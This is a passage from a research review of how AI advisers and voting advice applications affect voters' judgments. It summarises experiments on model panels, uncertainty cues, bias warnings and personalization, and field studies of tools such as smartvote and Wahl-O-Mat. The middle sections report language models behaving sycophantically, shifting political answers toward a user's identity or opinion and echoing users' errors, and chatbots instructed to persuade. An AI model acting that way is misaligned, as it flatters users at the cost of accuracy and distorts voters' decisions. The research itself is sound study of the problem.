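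Tsuchiya and Baba used two ratios to separate good reliance from bad. The first is how often people switch to the correct answer when they start out wrong and the panel's majority is right. The second is how often people keep the correct answer when they start out right and the majority is wrong. Suppose a voter answers 15 factual questions about ballot measures. On ten of them the voter starts out wrong and the majority is right, and the voter switches to the correct answer on six, so the first ratio is 60 percent. On the other five the voter starts out right and the majority is wrong, and the voter keeps the correct answer on two, so the second ratio is 40 percent. A voter who always copied the majority would score 100 percent on the first ratio and 0 percent on the second, and one who always ignored the panel would score the reverse.

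In the five-adviser groups, the ratios changed with the size of the majority. Each cell below gives the rate of switching to a correct majority's answer, then the rate of keeping a correct answer when the majority was wrong.

| Panel's verdicts | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 99%, 20% | 68%, 58% | 63%, 44% |
| 4–1 | 80%, 51% | 35%, 50% | 43%, 62% |
| 3–2 | 31%, 68% | 22%, 84% | 24%, 67% |

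When all five advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had initially been right kept their answer a fifth of the time. Disagreement among the advisers made participants less likely to follow the panel, but they also rejected more of its good advice. On the reoffending task, when participants initially disagreed with the majority, their final answer was right 67 percent of the time if the panel was unanimous, 37 percent if one adviser dissented and 45 percent if the panel split 3–2.

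The sum of the two ratios roughly measures how well people told right majorities from wrong ones. The sum is 100 percent for someone who switches equally often toward both, and higher for someone who switches more often toward right ones. Averaged over the three tasks, it was about 117 percent for unanimous panels, 107 percent with one dissenter and 99 percent for a 3–2 split. These averages are imprecise, because only about 30 people did each task with five advisers and unanimous panels were seldom wrong, but they give no sign that seeing dissent made people better judges of the advice.

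Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the poor results after 3–2 splits to confusion. Confusion may be part of the cause, but they did not control which cases split the panel, and advisers probably split more often on hard cases. Some hesitation is also sensible, since a 3–2 majority is no more reliable than one adviser, even if the advisers err independently. Participants' confidence appropriately rose after unanimous advice on all three tasks and fell after a 3–2 split on two of them.

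People's sense of control again did not match their accuracy. On the income task, people with three advisers felt less ownership of their decisions than people with one or five, even though having three advisers made them more accurate than having one. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

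These results probably apply best to factual questions about a ballot measure, such as what it exempts. Nobody can calculate either ratio for a question of value, such as whether the rent cap is fair.

### Agreement that adds no information

Adding more advisers may influence people's opinions on social issues even when the extra advisers bring no new arguments. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The groups took turns presenting the same prepared arguments as the single chatbot. When the chatbots opposed the participant's view, opinions moved 0.51 points toward a group of three on a six-point scale, but 0.16 points away from a single chatbot. Five chatbots did not produce a larger shift than three. When the chatbots agreed with the participant, five made opinions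 more extreme than three did.

This was the panel experiment closest to contested policy. It was small, and three chatbots influenced participants significantly more than one on only one of the two topics. But since the prepared arguments were the same, the extra influence probably came from the number of chatbots. A display of five verdicts against the rent cap could have a similar effect on a voter who never reads the reasons.

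In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, unanimous panels were usually right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed this link between agreement and accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each price from the photographs alone, from the technical details alone, and from both together. Every participant saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones.

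The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the combined verdict more likely to be right, but participants treated it as if it did. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them made participants follow correct advice more often (80.0 percent of the time, up from 70.8) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0 percent, down from 37.5). When the separate verdicts disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

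Accuracy still improved somewhat, from 61.8 percent among people who saw only the combined verdict to 66.9 percent among those who also saw the separate verdicts and written explanations. The second group did better mainly because they followed the adviser more often and it was usually right. If an adviser were usually wrong about a ballot measure, following it more often would make voters less accurate.

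#### Correlation neglect

One explanation is correlation neglect, the habit of counting dependent sources as separate confirmations. Suppose five models, each right 80 percent of the time, all answer that the rent cap exempts new buildings. The odds that they are right are 1,024 to 1 if their errors are independent, but only 4 to 1 if all five took the answer from one website that is right 80 percent of the time. The voter sees the same 5–0 display in both cases. Real panels fall between the two because models from different companies share many errors, which makes splits rarer and unanimous mistakes more common, as Sasahara and colleagues found.

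Mishra and colleagues cannot establish that correlation neglect, or treating dependent sources as independent, caused their result. Participants got no feedback on whether agreement was a useful clue, and outside the laboratory it often is. But they cite evidence that people make this mistake even when told to count only independent support. A label explaining that two models share a base model may therefore not stop users from treating the models' agreement as independent support.

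A voter can also double-count their own evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's to estimate a number, such as how many fewer homes builders would put up under the cap. If the person wrongly treats the two as independent, the expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The three τ terms are the precision of the person's initial knowledge, the person's own evidence and the AI's evidence. The term λ measures how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's. If all three precisions are 1, the person's expected error without the AI is 0.5. An AI with separate evidence (λ = 0) reduces it to 0.33. An AI whose only evidence is a newspaper article the person has also read (λ = 1) raises it from 0.5 to 0.56.

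*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows that even a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of someone who double-counts repeated evidence. Distrust can partly compensate, because a person who gives the AI too little weight also gives the repeated evidence less weight. Bennouna applied the paper's model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with AI help. The AI had raised accuracy by 21 points, although people gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People can therefore double-count evidence and still rely on AI too little overall.

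### Stated confidence, sources and contradictions

A voter who uses only one model can't see where models disagree, but the app can display that model's confidence. It can prompt the model for a percentage or use the probability the model assigned to each word in its answer. The percentages models give are often too high, and a word's probability may be a poor guide to whether the claim is true. For example, a model could assign a high probability to the next word being a year and still give the wrong year for the rent cap's exemption.

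In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people difficult medical questions and, in most groups, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with them less often and were right more often than people who saw no such phrase. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but…", had weaker, statistically insignificant effects.

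The researchers attached the phrases to both correct and incorrect answers, so the wording did not reliably identify errors. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers. For a system that is almost always right, the same caution might do more harm than good.

More detailed displays have not worked better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three uncertainty displays in a medical experiment with 192 people: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, and shading on individual words. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed, and the step-by-step scores also led them to search the web and check links less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.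 People may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking, which would be a serious drawback when voters could easily read the text of a ballot measure themselves.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources instead. In the experiment, 308 people answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. An AI answered half of the questions correctly.

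| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people judge the answers, increasing agreement with right ones and reducing it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. However, the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and an AI that cites an unreliable website might get the same boost in credibility.

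Contradictions helped people notice some errors. In the Brazil example, the wrong answer claimed that the country had more than two-thirds of the continent's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so those questions may have differed in other ways. None of the correct answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have rejected those too.

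Links probably help a voter most with questions about what the rent cap does, because the official text can settle them. A confidence score is also easy to interpret for those questions. It is much less clear what it would mean for a model to be 70 percent confident that the cap is fair, and a voter might take the number as a measure of moral authority. Highlighting contradictions would also need care, because a balanced survey of the arguments deliberately includes opposing claims.

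### Warnings about bias and persuasion

Both of the main experiments on warnings were about politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six misconceptions, such as the belief that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, had three rounds to argue for the view of most academic economists and was instructed to stay truthful.

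Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and a quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, so Republicans read about a liberal slant and Democrats about a conservative one. Half of this group also read about statements and donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

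Without a message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The stronger partisan warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent, to a drop of 0.86 points, and the lighter one reduced it by 23 percent, to a drop of 0.93 points. Without a message, 34.4 percent of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent after the stronger warning. The general notice had no detectable effect.

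People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits better with people defending their party's side than with independent reasoning. The warning also reduced persuasion when the misconception went against the usual position of the person's own party. For example, a Democrat who believed that tax cuts pay for themselves might resist a correction that most Democrats would welcome. This suggests that people were reacting to the source more than to the argument.

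The warnings contained no information about whether ChatGPT was right on the topic, and different people received warnings of opposite slants in the same model. If the economists are right, the warnings left people less accurate. They also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots and made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. A politician could exploit this effect by calling an accurate adviser biased.

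*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that named no party. It said that chatbots can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot always tried to change the person's view.

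Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in opinion by 48 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 37 to 59 percent. The effect was small, about 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, because the chatbots had not moved people far to begin with. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference.

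This warning worked even though DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice did not. The notice was about bias that developers try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's warning raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation. People may discount an adviser more when they suspect manipulation than when they expect honest mistakes. But the topics and instructions also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether this explains the results.

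#### Discernment or distrust

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which suggests that their warning was at least partly targeted. But a warning could leave people's stated trust in AI unchanged and still lead them to reject a good answer. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether people became more discerning or just more sceptical, because every chatbot in their experiments was trying to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot always argued for the economists' view, so their experiment cannot answer the question either, although its results look more like distrust than discernment.

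Researchers could test this directly by adding a warning to the trial proposed earlier, in which advisers give both correct and wrong advice. Suppose that, without a warning, voters follow 60 percent of correct advice about the rent cap's exemptions and 50 percent of wrong advice. If the warning lowers these rates to 30 and 25 percent, voters trust the advisers less and are slightly worse at telling correct advice from wrong. If it lowers them to 55 and 25 percent, voters are much better at telling the two apart. For questions of value, researchers could compare a chatbot secretly instructed to favour one side with one that presents both sides fairly, and check whether the warning reduces only the first one's influence.

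A warning that only made people distrust a shared adviser, without improving their reasoning, could still protect an electorate. In the earlier example of 1,001 voters, the majority was right about 80 percent of the time if 15 percent of the voters followed the adviser. If a warning halved that share, the majority would be right about 94 percent of the time, because the other voters could outvote the adviser's mistakes more often. The voters who stopped following the adviser would themselves be right less often than before.

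## Studies of advisers fitted to the user's own politics

Steerable pluralism, in which a model answers from a perspective the user specifies, would let a voter who distrusts a chatbot's slant replace that slant with their own. One voter could ask about the rent cap as someone who puts present tenants first, and another as someone who puts newcomers first. The case for such an adviser is that its recommendation depends on each voter's values, not on the company's opinion about how much a tenant's security should count. Because voters differ, they would not all get the same recommendation. The adviser also saves effort, since a voter facing 14 propositions can state their priorities once and have the model apply them to each measure.

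The first objection to fitted advisers is that they may get facts wrong. If the two voters disagree about who matters most, they should get different recommendations but the same account of which buildings the cap exempts. A model that imitates a tenants' group may repeat the group's mistakes along with its priorities, and everyone who chose that perspective then shares those mistakes. A fitted adviser may also just supply reasons for what the user already thought. The developer also keeps some control, because the model's training determines what it presents as "a conservative view."

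### Chosen steering, inferred personalization and sycophancy

A language model bases each word on all the text it has been given: the developer's instructions, anything the app has added about the user, and the conversation so far. Users can steer the model themselves with an instruction in that text, such as "Answer as a tenants' union organiser would." They know about this instruction and can change it.

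Personalization based on past chats relies on text the voter may never see. The app can add earlier conversations in full to each new question, or add a short profile that a model has written from them. If a voter once asked about eviction notices, the profile might record that they rent, and later answers could favour the rent cap with no explanation.

Sycophancy probably comes largely from training, because developers adjust models toward answers that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly. A model doesn't need a profile of the user to be sycophantic, since a remark like "I think the cap is a terrible idea" can be enough to trigger it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) describe another, simpler mechanism in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Words already in a conversation become more likely to recur, so a model can repeat a user's mistake even if it hasn't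 learned to please.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of a user's identity and stated opinion separately in 13 models. They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a news event that contained evidence for both sides. To each dilemma they added a description of the user as one of nine types of American voter, a first-person opinion, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored the replies on a left-right political scale. Some models shifted more in response to opinions and others in response to identities, and a model's susceptibility to one did not predict its susceptibility to the other.

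The researchers also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. This changed each model's starting position but had little effect on how far it then moved toward the user. Openly choosing an adviser's slant therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy. A voter who picks a libertarian adviser and then argues for the rent cap may still pull it toward their own view.

Models can also adapt more to users of one party than the other. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only the asker's stated identity. Across 30,990 responses, the models shifted eight times as far to the right as to the left. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the left-leaning answers models usually give in such tests are already partly sycophancy toward the kind of person who seems to be asking.

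Real chat histories affect political answers less than these labels might suggest. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks and then rated explanations of policies on ten political topics. Giving a model their chats did not, by itself, make its explanations match their politics more closely. When the model could infer their politics accurately, the match improved by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them accurately for 71 percent of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent.

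When the same researchers tested personal advice, condensed profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 percentage points more likely to find no fault with a user who was in the wrong, compared with 12 points for full chats. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain much of the difference. Neither the profiles nor the chats significantly changed GPT 5.1's responses.

### Kelley and Riedl on the independence of models

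Personalization can also make a model less agreeable. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared nine models' replies with and without a description of the user's age, job, personality and similar traits. Another model judged which reply in each pair was more validating, or more accepting of the user's views. If personalization made no difference, the judge would pick the personalized reply 50 percent of the time.

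When users asked for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 66 percent of pairs but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27 percent. In debates, it was more open to the user's position in 70 percent. Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role, which was adviser in the first task and social peer in the debates. If they are right, a voter who asks "What should I consider about the rent cap?" might be challenged more than one who says, "I strongly disagree with you." But the tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not test different roles on the same question.

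In ten-round arguments with one model, a description of the user did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often, but rebuttals that drew on the user's supposed personal experience did. A model that would hold its position against a general objection may therefore abandon it when a user says, "My own rent doubled last year."

All of these users were simulated, and their descriptions did not include political views. The paper also uses "epistemic independence" to mean that the model holds its position or questions the user's assumptions, so a model could score perfectly even if its users deferred to it completely. The results therefore describe the advice that people might receive, but not how it would affect their judgment.

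### What slanted and agreeable advisers do to people

Users can slant an adviser's answers through the questions they ask. Selective exposure is the tendency to seek out information that fits one's views. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early study with GPT-4, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research health care, sanctuary cities or student debt, using either web search or a chatbot that drew on the same balanced documents. They measured the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view, minus the share that opposed it. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with web search and about 15 to 16 with the chatbot.

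In a second experiment, the difference was 43 points with a chatbot that leaned the user's way, 16 with a neutral one and 12 with one that leaned the other way. The agreeing chatbot led people to ask more one-sided questions, and the opposing one did little to reduce them. People who used the agreeing chatbot did not rate it as significantly more biased than others rated the neutral one.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested slants that users had not chosen. They assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. Participants discussed obscure policies and divided a city budget. Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5.

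The groups whose model matched their party more closely resemble people using a fitted adviser. Their budgets also shifted significantly compared with the neutral group's in all four spending areas. On the policies, matched models turned people against the other side's proposals but did not significantly raise support for their own side's, perhaps because that support was already high. About 54 percent of people with a slanted model noticed the slant, and the researchers found no sign that noticing it protected them from its influence. This is weak evidence about whether warnings would help, because the experiment did not randomly determine who noticed.

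An adviser matched to the user's politics might at least be harmless when it answers factual questions. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1, one limited to left-leaning news sources and the other to right-leaning ones, though both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale before and after using a chatbot.

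In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots. Trust rose by 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline and fell by 0.96 when it wrongly called one false. Whether the chatbot shared the user's politics made little difference. People accepted both corrections and mistakes from the other side's chatbot.

In the second experiment, 89 percent of liberals and 64 percent of conservatives chose the like-minded chatbot. The right-leaning chatbot was somewhat less accurate on true headlines, so if people could choose freely, more of its errors would reach conservatives.

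An adviser can also repeat a user's own errors back to them. Koyuturk and colleagues had 60 people rank items in survival scenarios, discuss their rankings with GPT-4o and then submit final ones. People who began with worse rankings got worse advice, and the more of their wrong items the advice repeated, the less accurate their final rankings were. The researchers call this sycophantic dependence. GPT-4o may have made some of the same mistakes without seeing the user's ranking, and the experiment had no comparison group to show how often this happened. Similarly, a voter who mistakenly tells a chatbot that the rent cap covers new buildings may get back an analysis that assumes it does.

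The best evidence against the fear that advisers will reinforce users' existing leanings comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks that included investing, sharing money and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they leaned, and then either talked to a chatbot or did not. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Accuracy also improved on tasks with correct answers.

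Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, choices converged less but were still not significantly more polarized than without a chatbot. The convergence is a mixed result for statistical independence, because the chatbot is also a shared influence.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a less reassuring result from three experiments on four political topics, with 3,285 participants. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts caused this effect, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no such effect in those experiments, so the two sets of results are compatible. Ordinary agreeableness may do little harm if the answer still includes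 inconvenient facts. Leaving those facts out is more dangerous, and a voter who asks for a partisan adviser may be asking for one that omits them.

### Shared decisions and shared reasons

An adviser can share a voter's values and still recommend the opposite vote. It might tell a renter who cares most about keeping neighbours together to oppose a rent cap, because the neighbours' grown children will need somewhere to live. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want such advice. They measured 121 people's values with a 21-item questionnaire and showed them three advisers' replies to eight everyday, non-political dilemmas.

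| Adviser | Chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Reasons from the user's values, recommends the opposite decision | 40% |
| Reasons from the user's values, recommends the decision they favour | 31% |
| Reasons from other values, recommends the decision the user's values favour | 29% |

The researchers infer that people may want alternatives grounded in what they care about. But two of the three advisers always recommended the same decision, so people who wanted that recommendation split their choices between them. Those two together received 60 percent of choices, compared with 67 percent if people had chosen at random, so people did prefer a contrary recommendation, but only modestly. The researchers also used a questionnaire to predict which decision people's values favoured and did not ask what they would actually do, so some may have chosen the "opposite" advice because they agreed with it.

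The preference disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies. They also became warier as the adviser gained control, with 12 percent wanting no adviser when they would only consult it and 38 percent when it would act for them.

### Two camps with their own advisers

In the earlier example, each of the 1,001 voters followed one shared adviser with probability 0.3. Suppose those voters now form two camps of almost equal size, renters and owners, and each camp gets its own adviser, as accurate as the shared one. Each voter follows their camp's adviser with probability 0.4 because it seems to be on their side.

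Karge's formula gives the correlation between two voters in the same camp. For voters in different camps, the correlation is that figure times the correlation between the two advisers' errors.

| Advisers | Correlation within a camp | Correlation between camps | Electorate's majority is right | Camps' majorities disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared adviser | 0.06 | 0.06 | 80% | almost never |
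| One per camp, separate errors | 0.11 | 0 | 95% | 32% of questions |
| One per camp, errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 86% | 13% |
| One per camp, separate errors, camps split 60–40 | 0.11 | 0 | 84% | 32% |

With separate errors and equal camps, the average correlation nearly doubles within each camp but falls slightly across all pairs of voters, from 0.061 to 0.056. The electorate does better because one camp can usually outvote the other's mistake. But renters and owners now hold different majority beliefs about the facts on a third of questions, which makes it harder for them to argue about whether the cap is fair.

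The advantage of fitted advisers over a shared one shrinks if one camp is larger, because its adviser's mistakes are harder to outvote. It also shrinks if both advisers are the same model with different instructions, since they would probably share many errors. If the two advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average correlation across the electorate rises to 0.09, higher than with the shared adviser.

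The increase within each camp comes entirely from the assumption that people follow a like-minded adviser more often. He and colleagues found little sign that people do so with fact-checks. If voters followed the camp advisers only as often as the shared one, the correlation within camps would stay at 0.06 and the average would fall to 0.03. Disagreement between the camps on questions of value is not a defect, as long as it reflects the voters' own priorities.

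### Visible settings, stated values and opposing views

An app could show which perspective it is using and whether the voter chose it or the app inferred it, and offer an answer without it. None of these experiments tested whether such a setting reduces deference. The chatbots that He and colleagues built came close to this design, with a list of example news outlets and red or blue labels on their sources, and people still followed the chatbots' wrong verdicts. But the study had no unlabelled version for comparison, so the labels may have reduced deference somewhat.

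An adviser that asks voters for their values before giving advice would replace a hidden profile with one they can inspect and correct. Park and colleagues showed that a short questionnaire is enough to build such advisers, but they measured only which ones people preferred. None of these studies compared stated values with inferred ones, or planted errors to see who noticed. A cautious design would have the model answer factual questions before it receives the profile, then use the voter's values only to weigh the answers. The profile could then not alter the facts, but it could still lead the model to emphasize them misleadingly.

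In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, chatbots that challenged people made their attitudes less extreme and less certain, but people saw those chatbots as highly biased. Sharma and colleagues found that a chatbot with opposing views did not significantly reduce one-sided queries, although essays written afterwards were somewhat more balanced. Neither study tested an opposing view as a default that users could switch off. Given the choices people made among the three advisers, voters might keep such a default on longer if its objections were based on their own values rather than a political opponent's.

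Teaching users to resist sycophancy has had limited success. Koyuturk and colleagues trained about half of their participants to leave their assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. GPT-4o was less likely to place the trained participants' wrong items in the same positions they had than it was for a group given general advice on prompting. But it repeated the wrong items about as often for both groups, and the trained group's final rankings were no more accurate.

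## Field studies of voting advice applications

Voting advice applications (VAAs) gave voters tailored advice long before chatbots did, and researchers have studied their effects in dozens of real elections. The first VAA was a paper questionnaire for Dutch high school students in 1989, according to *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?* (Germann, Mendez and Gemenis, 2023). *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries have had at least one. It also reports that the Dutch website Stemwijzer grew from 6,500 users in its first online edition in 1998 to more than 9 million in 2023, and that Germans used Wahl-O-Mat, their country's best-known VAA, about 26 million times during the 2025 federal election. Such counts can include repeat visits.

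### From statements to a ranking

The designers of a VAA choose the issues and write a short statement on each, such as "The state should cap yearly rent increases." They then need every party's position on every statement. Experts work out the positions for the British VAA WhoGetsMyVote, while the Swiss VAA smartvote sends its questionnaire to the candidates. About 73 percent of candidates responded in cantonal elections between 2015 and 2018, so the candidate closest to a voter's views could be missing from the results.

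Voters answer the same statements. WhoGetsMyVote had 25 in 2024, with five possible answers from complete disagreement to complete agreement. Smartvote has about 70, or about 35 in a shorter version, and voters can give some statements more weight than others. The software calculates how close each party or candidate is to the voter and displays a ranking, often as a bar chart. Some VAAs also rate how good each match is. The ones that Germann, Mendez and Gemenis studied scored parties from −100 to +100 and showed scores above 40 in green, as a strong match, and scores below 0 in red.

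The calculation can decide which party comes first. Suppose a VAA has five statements on housing, and a voter agrees with all of them.

| Statement | Party A | Party B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap yearly rent increases | Agrees | Neutral |
| Build more public housing | Agrees | Neutral |
| Tax empty homes | Agrees | Neutral |
| Simplify building permits | Rejects | Agrees |
| Sell unused public land to builders | Rejects | Agrees |

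If the VAA counts matches, party A wins by three matches to two. WhoGetsMyVote instead adds up distances, a rule known as the City Block method. The distance from agreement to neutrality is one step, and from agreement to rejection it is two. Party A is then 2 + 2 = 4 steps from the voter and party B is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 steps away, so party B wins.

Counting matches and adding distances are both defensible scoring rules. Counting matches gives a neutral party no more credit than a hostile one, which suits a voter who wants a rent cap and expects a neutral party to do nothing about it. A voter who mainly wants nobody to block the cap is better served by adding distances, which gives partial credit for neutrality. But adding distances also rewards vagueness, because a party that is neutral on everything is never more than one step from any voter on any statement.

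Weights can reverse the result again. If the voter gives the rent cap and public housing double weight, party B's distance rises to 5 while party A's stays at 4, and party A wins under both rules.

The choice of statements matters just as much. Without the statement on public land, party A is 2 steps from the voter and party B is still 3 steps away, so party A wins under both rules. Without the statement on empty homes, the parties tie on matches and party B wins on distance. A designer could therefore change the winner by dropping one statement, without misrepresenting anyone's position.

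Germann, Mendez and Gemenis report that designers often try to balance issues pushed by left-wing and right-wing parties, so that no party benefits from having its favourite topics on the list. A longer list also reduces the effect of each statement. With 25 statements of equal weight, reversing a party's position on one changes its agreement with a voter by at most 4 percentage points. That matters only when two parties are close, as they often may be near the top of a ranking. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the quality of the advice depends on the choice and wording of statements, the coding of party positions and the method of comparison.

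### Effects on turnout and vote choice

In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined 55 estimates from 22 studies, with 73,673 participants in nine countries. On average, the odds of voting were 1.87 times as high for users of voting advice applications as for non-users. The odds of changing one's vote, the usual measure of an effect on vote choice, were 1.44 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 70 percent of non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 means that about 81 percent of users do.

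Most of those estimates came from comparing people who chose to use a VAA with people who didn't. In the randomized experiments, the odds ratios were only 1.24 for turnout and 1.04 for vote choice, and neither differed significantly from 1, the value for no effect. The turnout figure is also imprecise because it rests on five estimates. If 70 percent of people vote without a VAA, the 95 percent confidence interval for turnout with one runs from 68 to 80 percent.

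#### The Swiss rollout

Switzerland's cantons introduced smartvote at different times, which let researchers study its effects without relying on volunteers. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?*, Benesch, Heim and colleagues used official results from 135 elections between 1995 and 2018 to compare cantons before and after its introduction with cantons that did not yet have it. In national surveys, turnout was 16.9 percentage points higher among people who used smartvote than among those who didn't. But when a canton introduced it, turnout rose by an estimated 0.06 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

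This result is strong evidence that smartvote did not have a large effect on turnout in the cantons, but weaker evidence about its effect on individual users. Smartvote gave about 17 recommendations for every 100 people who voted, or about 7 for every 100 who were eligible. If it had made each user 10 percentage points more likely to vote, the canton's turnout would have risen by only about 0.7 points, too little for the study to detect.

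Smartvote may have changed how voters filled in their ballots. Swiss voters can cross out candidates on a party's list and write in candidates from other parties. The share of modified ballots rose by 2.0 percentage points (p = 0.064), and the share of votes for candidates written in from other lists rose by 2.5 percentage points (p = 0.086). Both results are only suggestive. No party's vote share changed significantly, and neither did the share going to incumbents. If voters did move between parties, the moves seem to have largely cancelled out, as one would expect from a tool that gives different people different advice.

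#### Experiments in live elections

Germann, Mendez and Gemenis built experiments into six real VAAs. Five ran before the 2019 European Parliament elections, in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK, and the sixth before the UK general election that December. They asked users how likely they were to vote for each party, some just before seeing the results and others just after. In all six experiments, people shifted toward the parties that the VAA presented as close to them. A good match raised the rated likelihood of voting for a party by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone eventually saw the results, so this design could measure only the immediate effect.

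A later experiment led by Germann and Cioroianu followed British voters through the 2024 general election campaign. About half of its 3,350 participants had to complete WhoGetsMyVote to finish a paid survey. The rest never saw a ranking, but they answered the same 25 policy questions, so the researchers knew which party would have come first for them.

| Effect on views of the top-ranked party | Right after use | About three days later | After the election |
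| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How close it seems on policy (0 to 10) | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Likelihood of ever voting for it (0 to 10) | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Share intending to vote for it, or who did | +3.7 points | +3.0 points | +1.6 points (not significant) |

Seeing the ranking made people who had been undecided 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote for the top-ranked party, but it hardly changed the votes of people who had already decided. Turnout did not change significantly.

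The same VAA was open to the public, and an experiment among about 29,000 of its users found an immediate effect on party preferences about half as large as the one in the paid survey. Germann and colleagues suspect that paid participants read the results more carefully. The effect may be larger in countries with proportional representation, because 14 percent of the British participants voted tactically. When the researchers replaced those tactical votes with the party each person would have preferred, the effect after the election rose from 1.6 to 3.0 points and became statistically significant.

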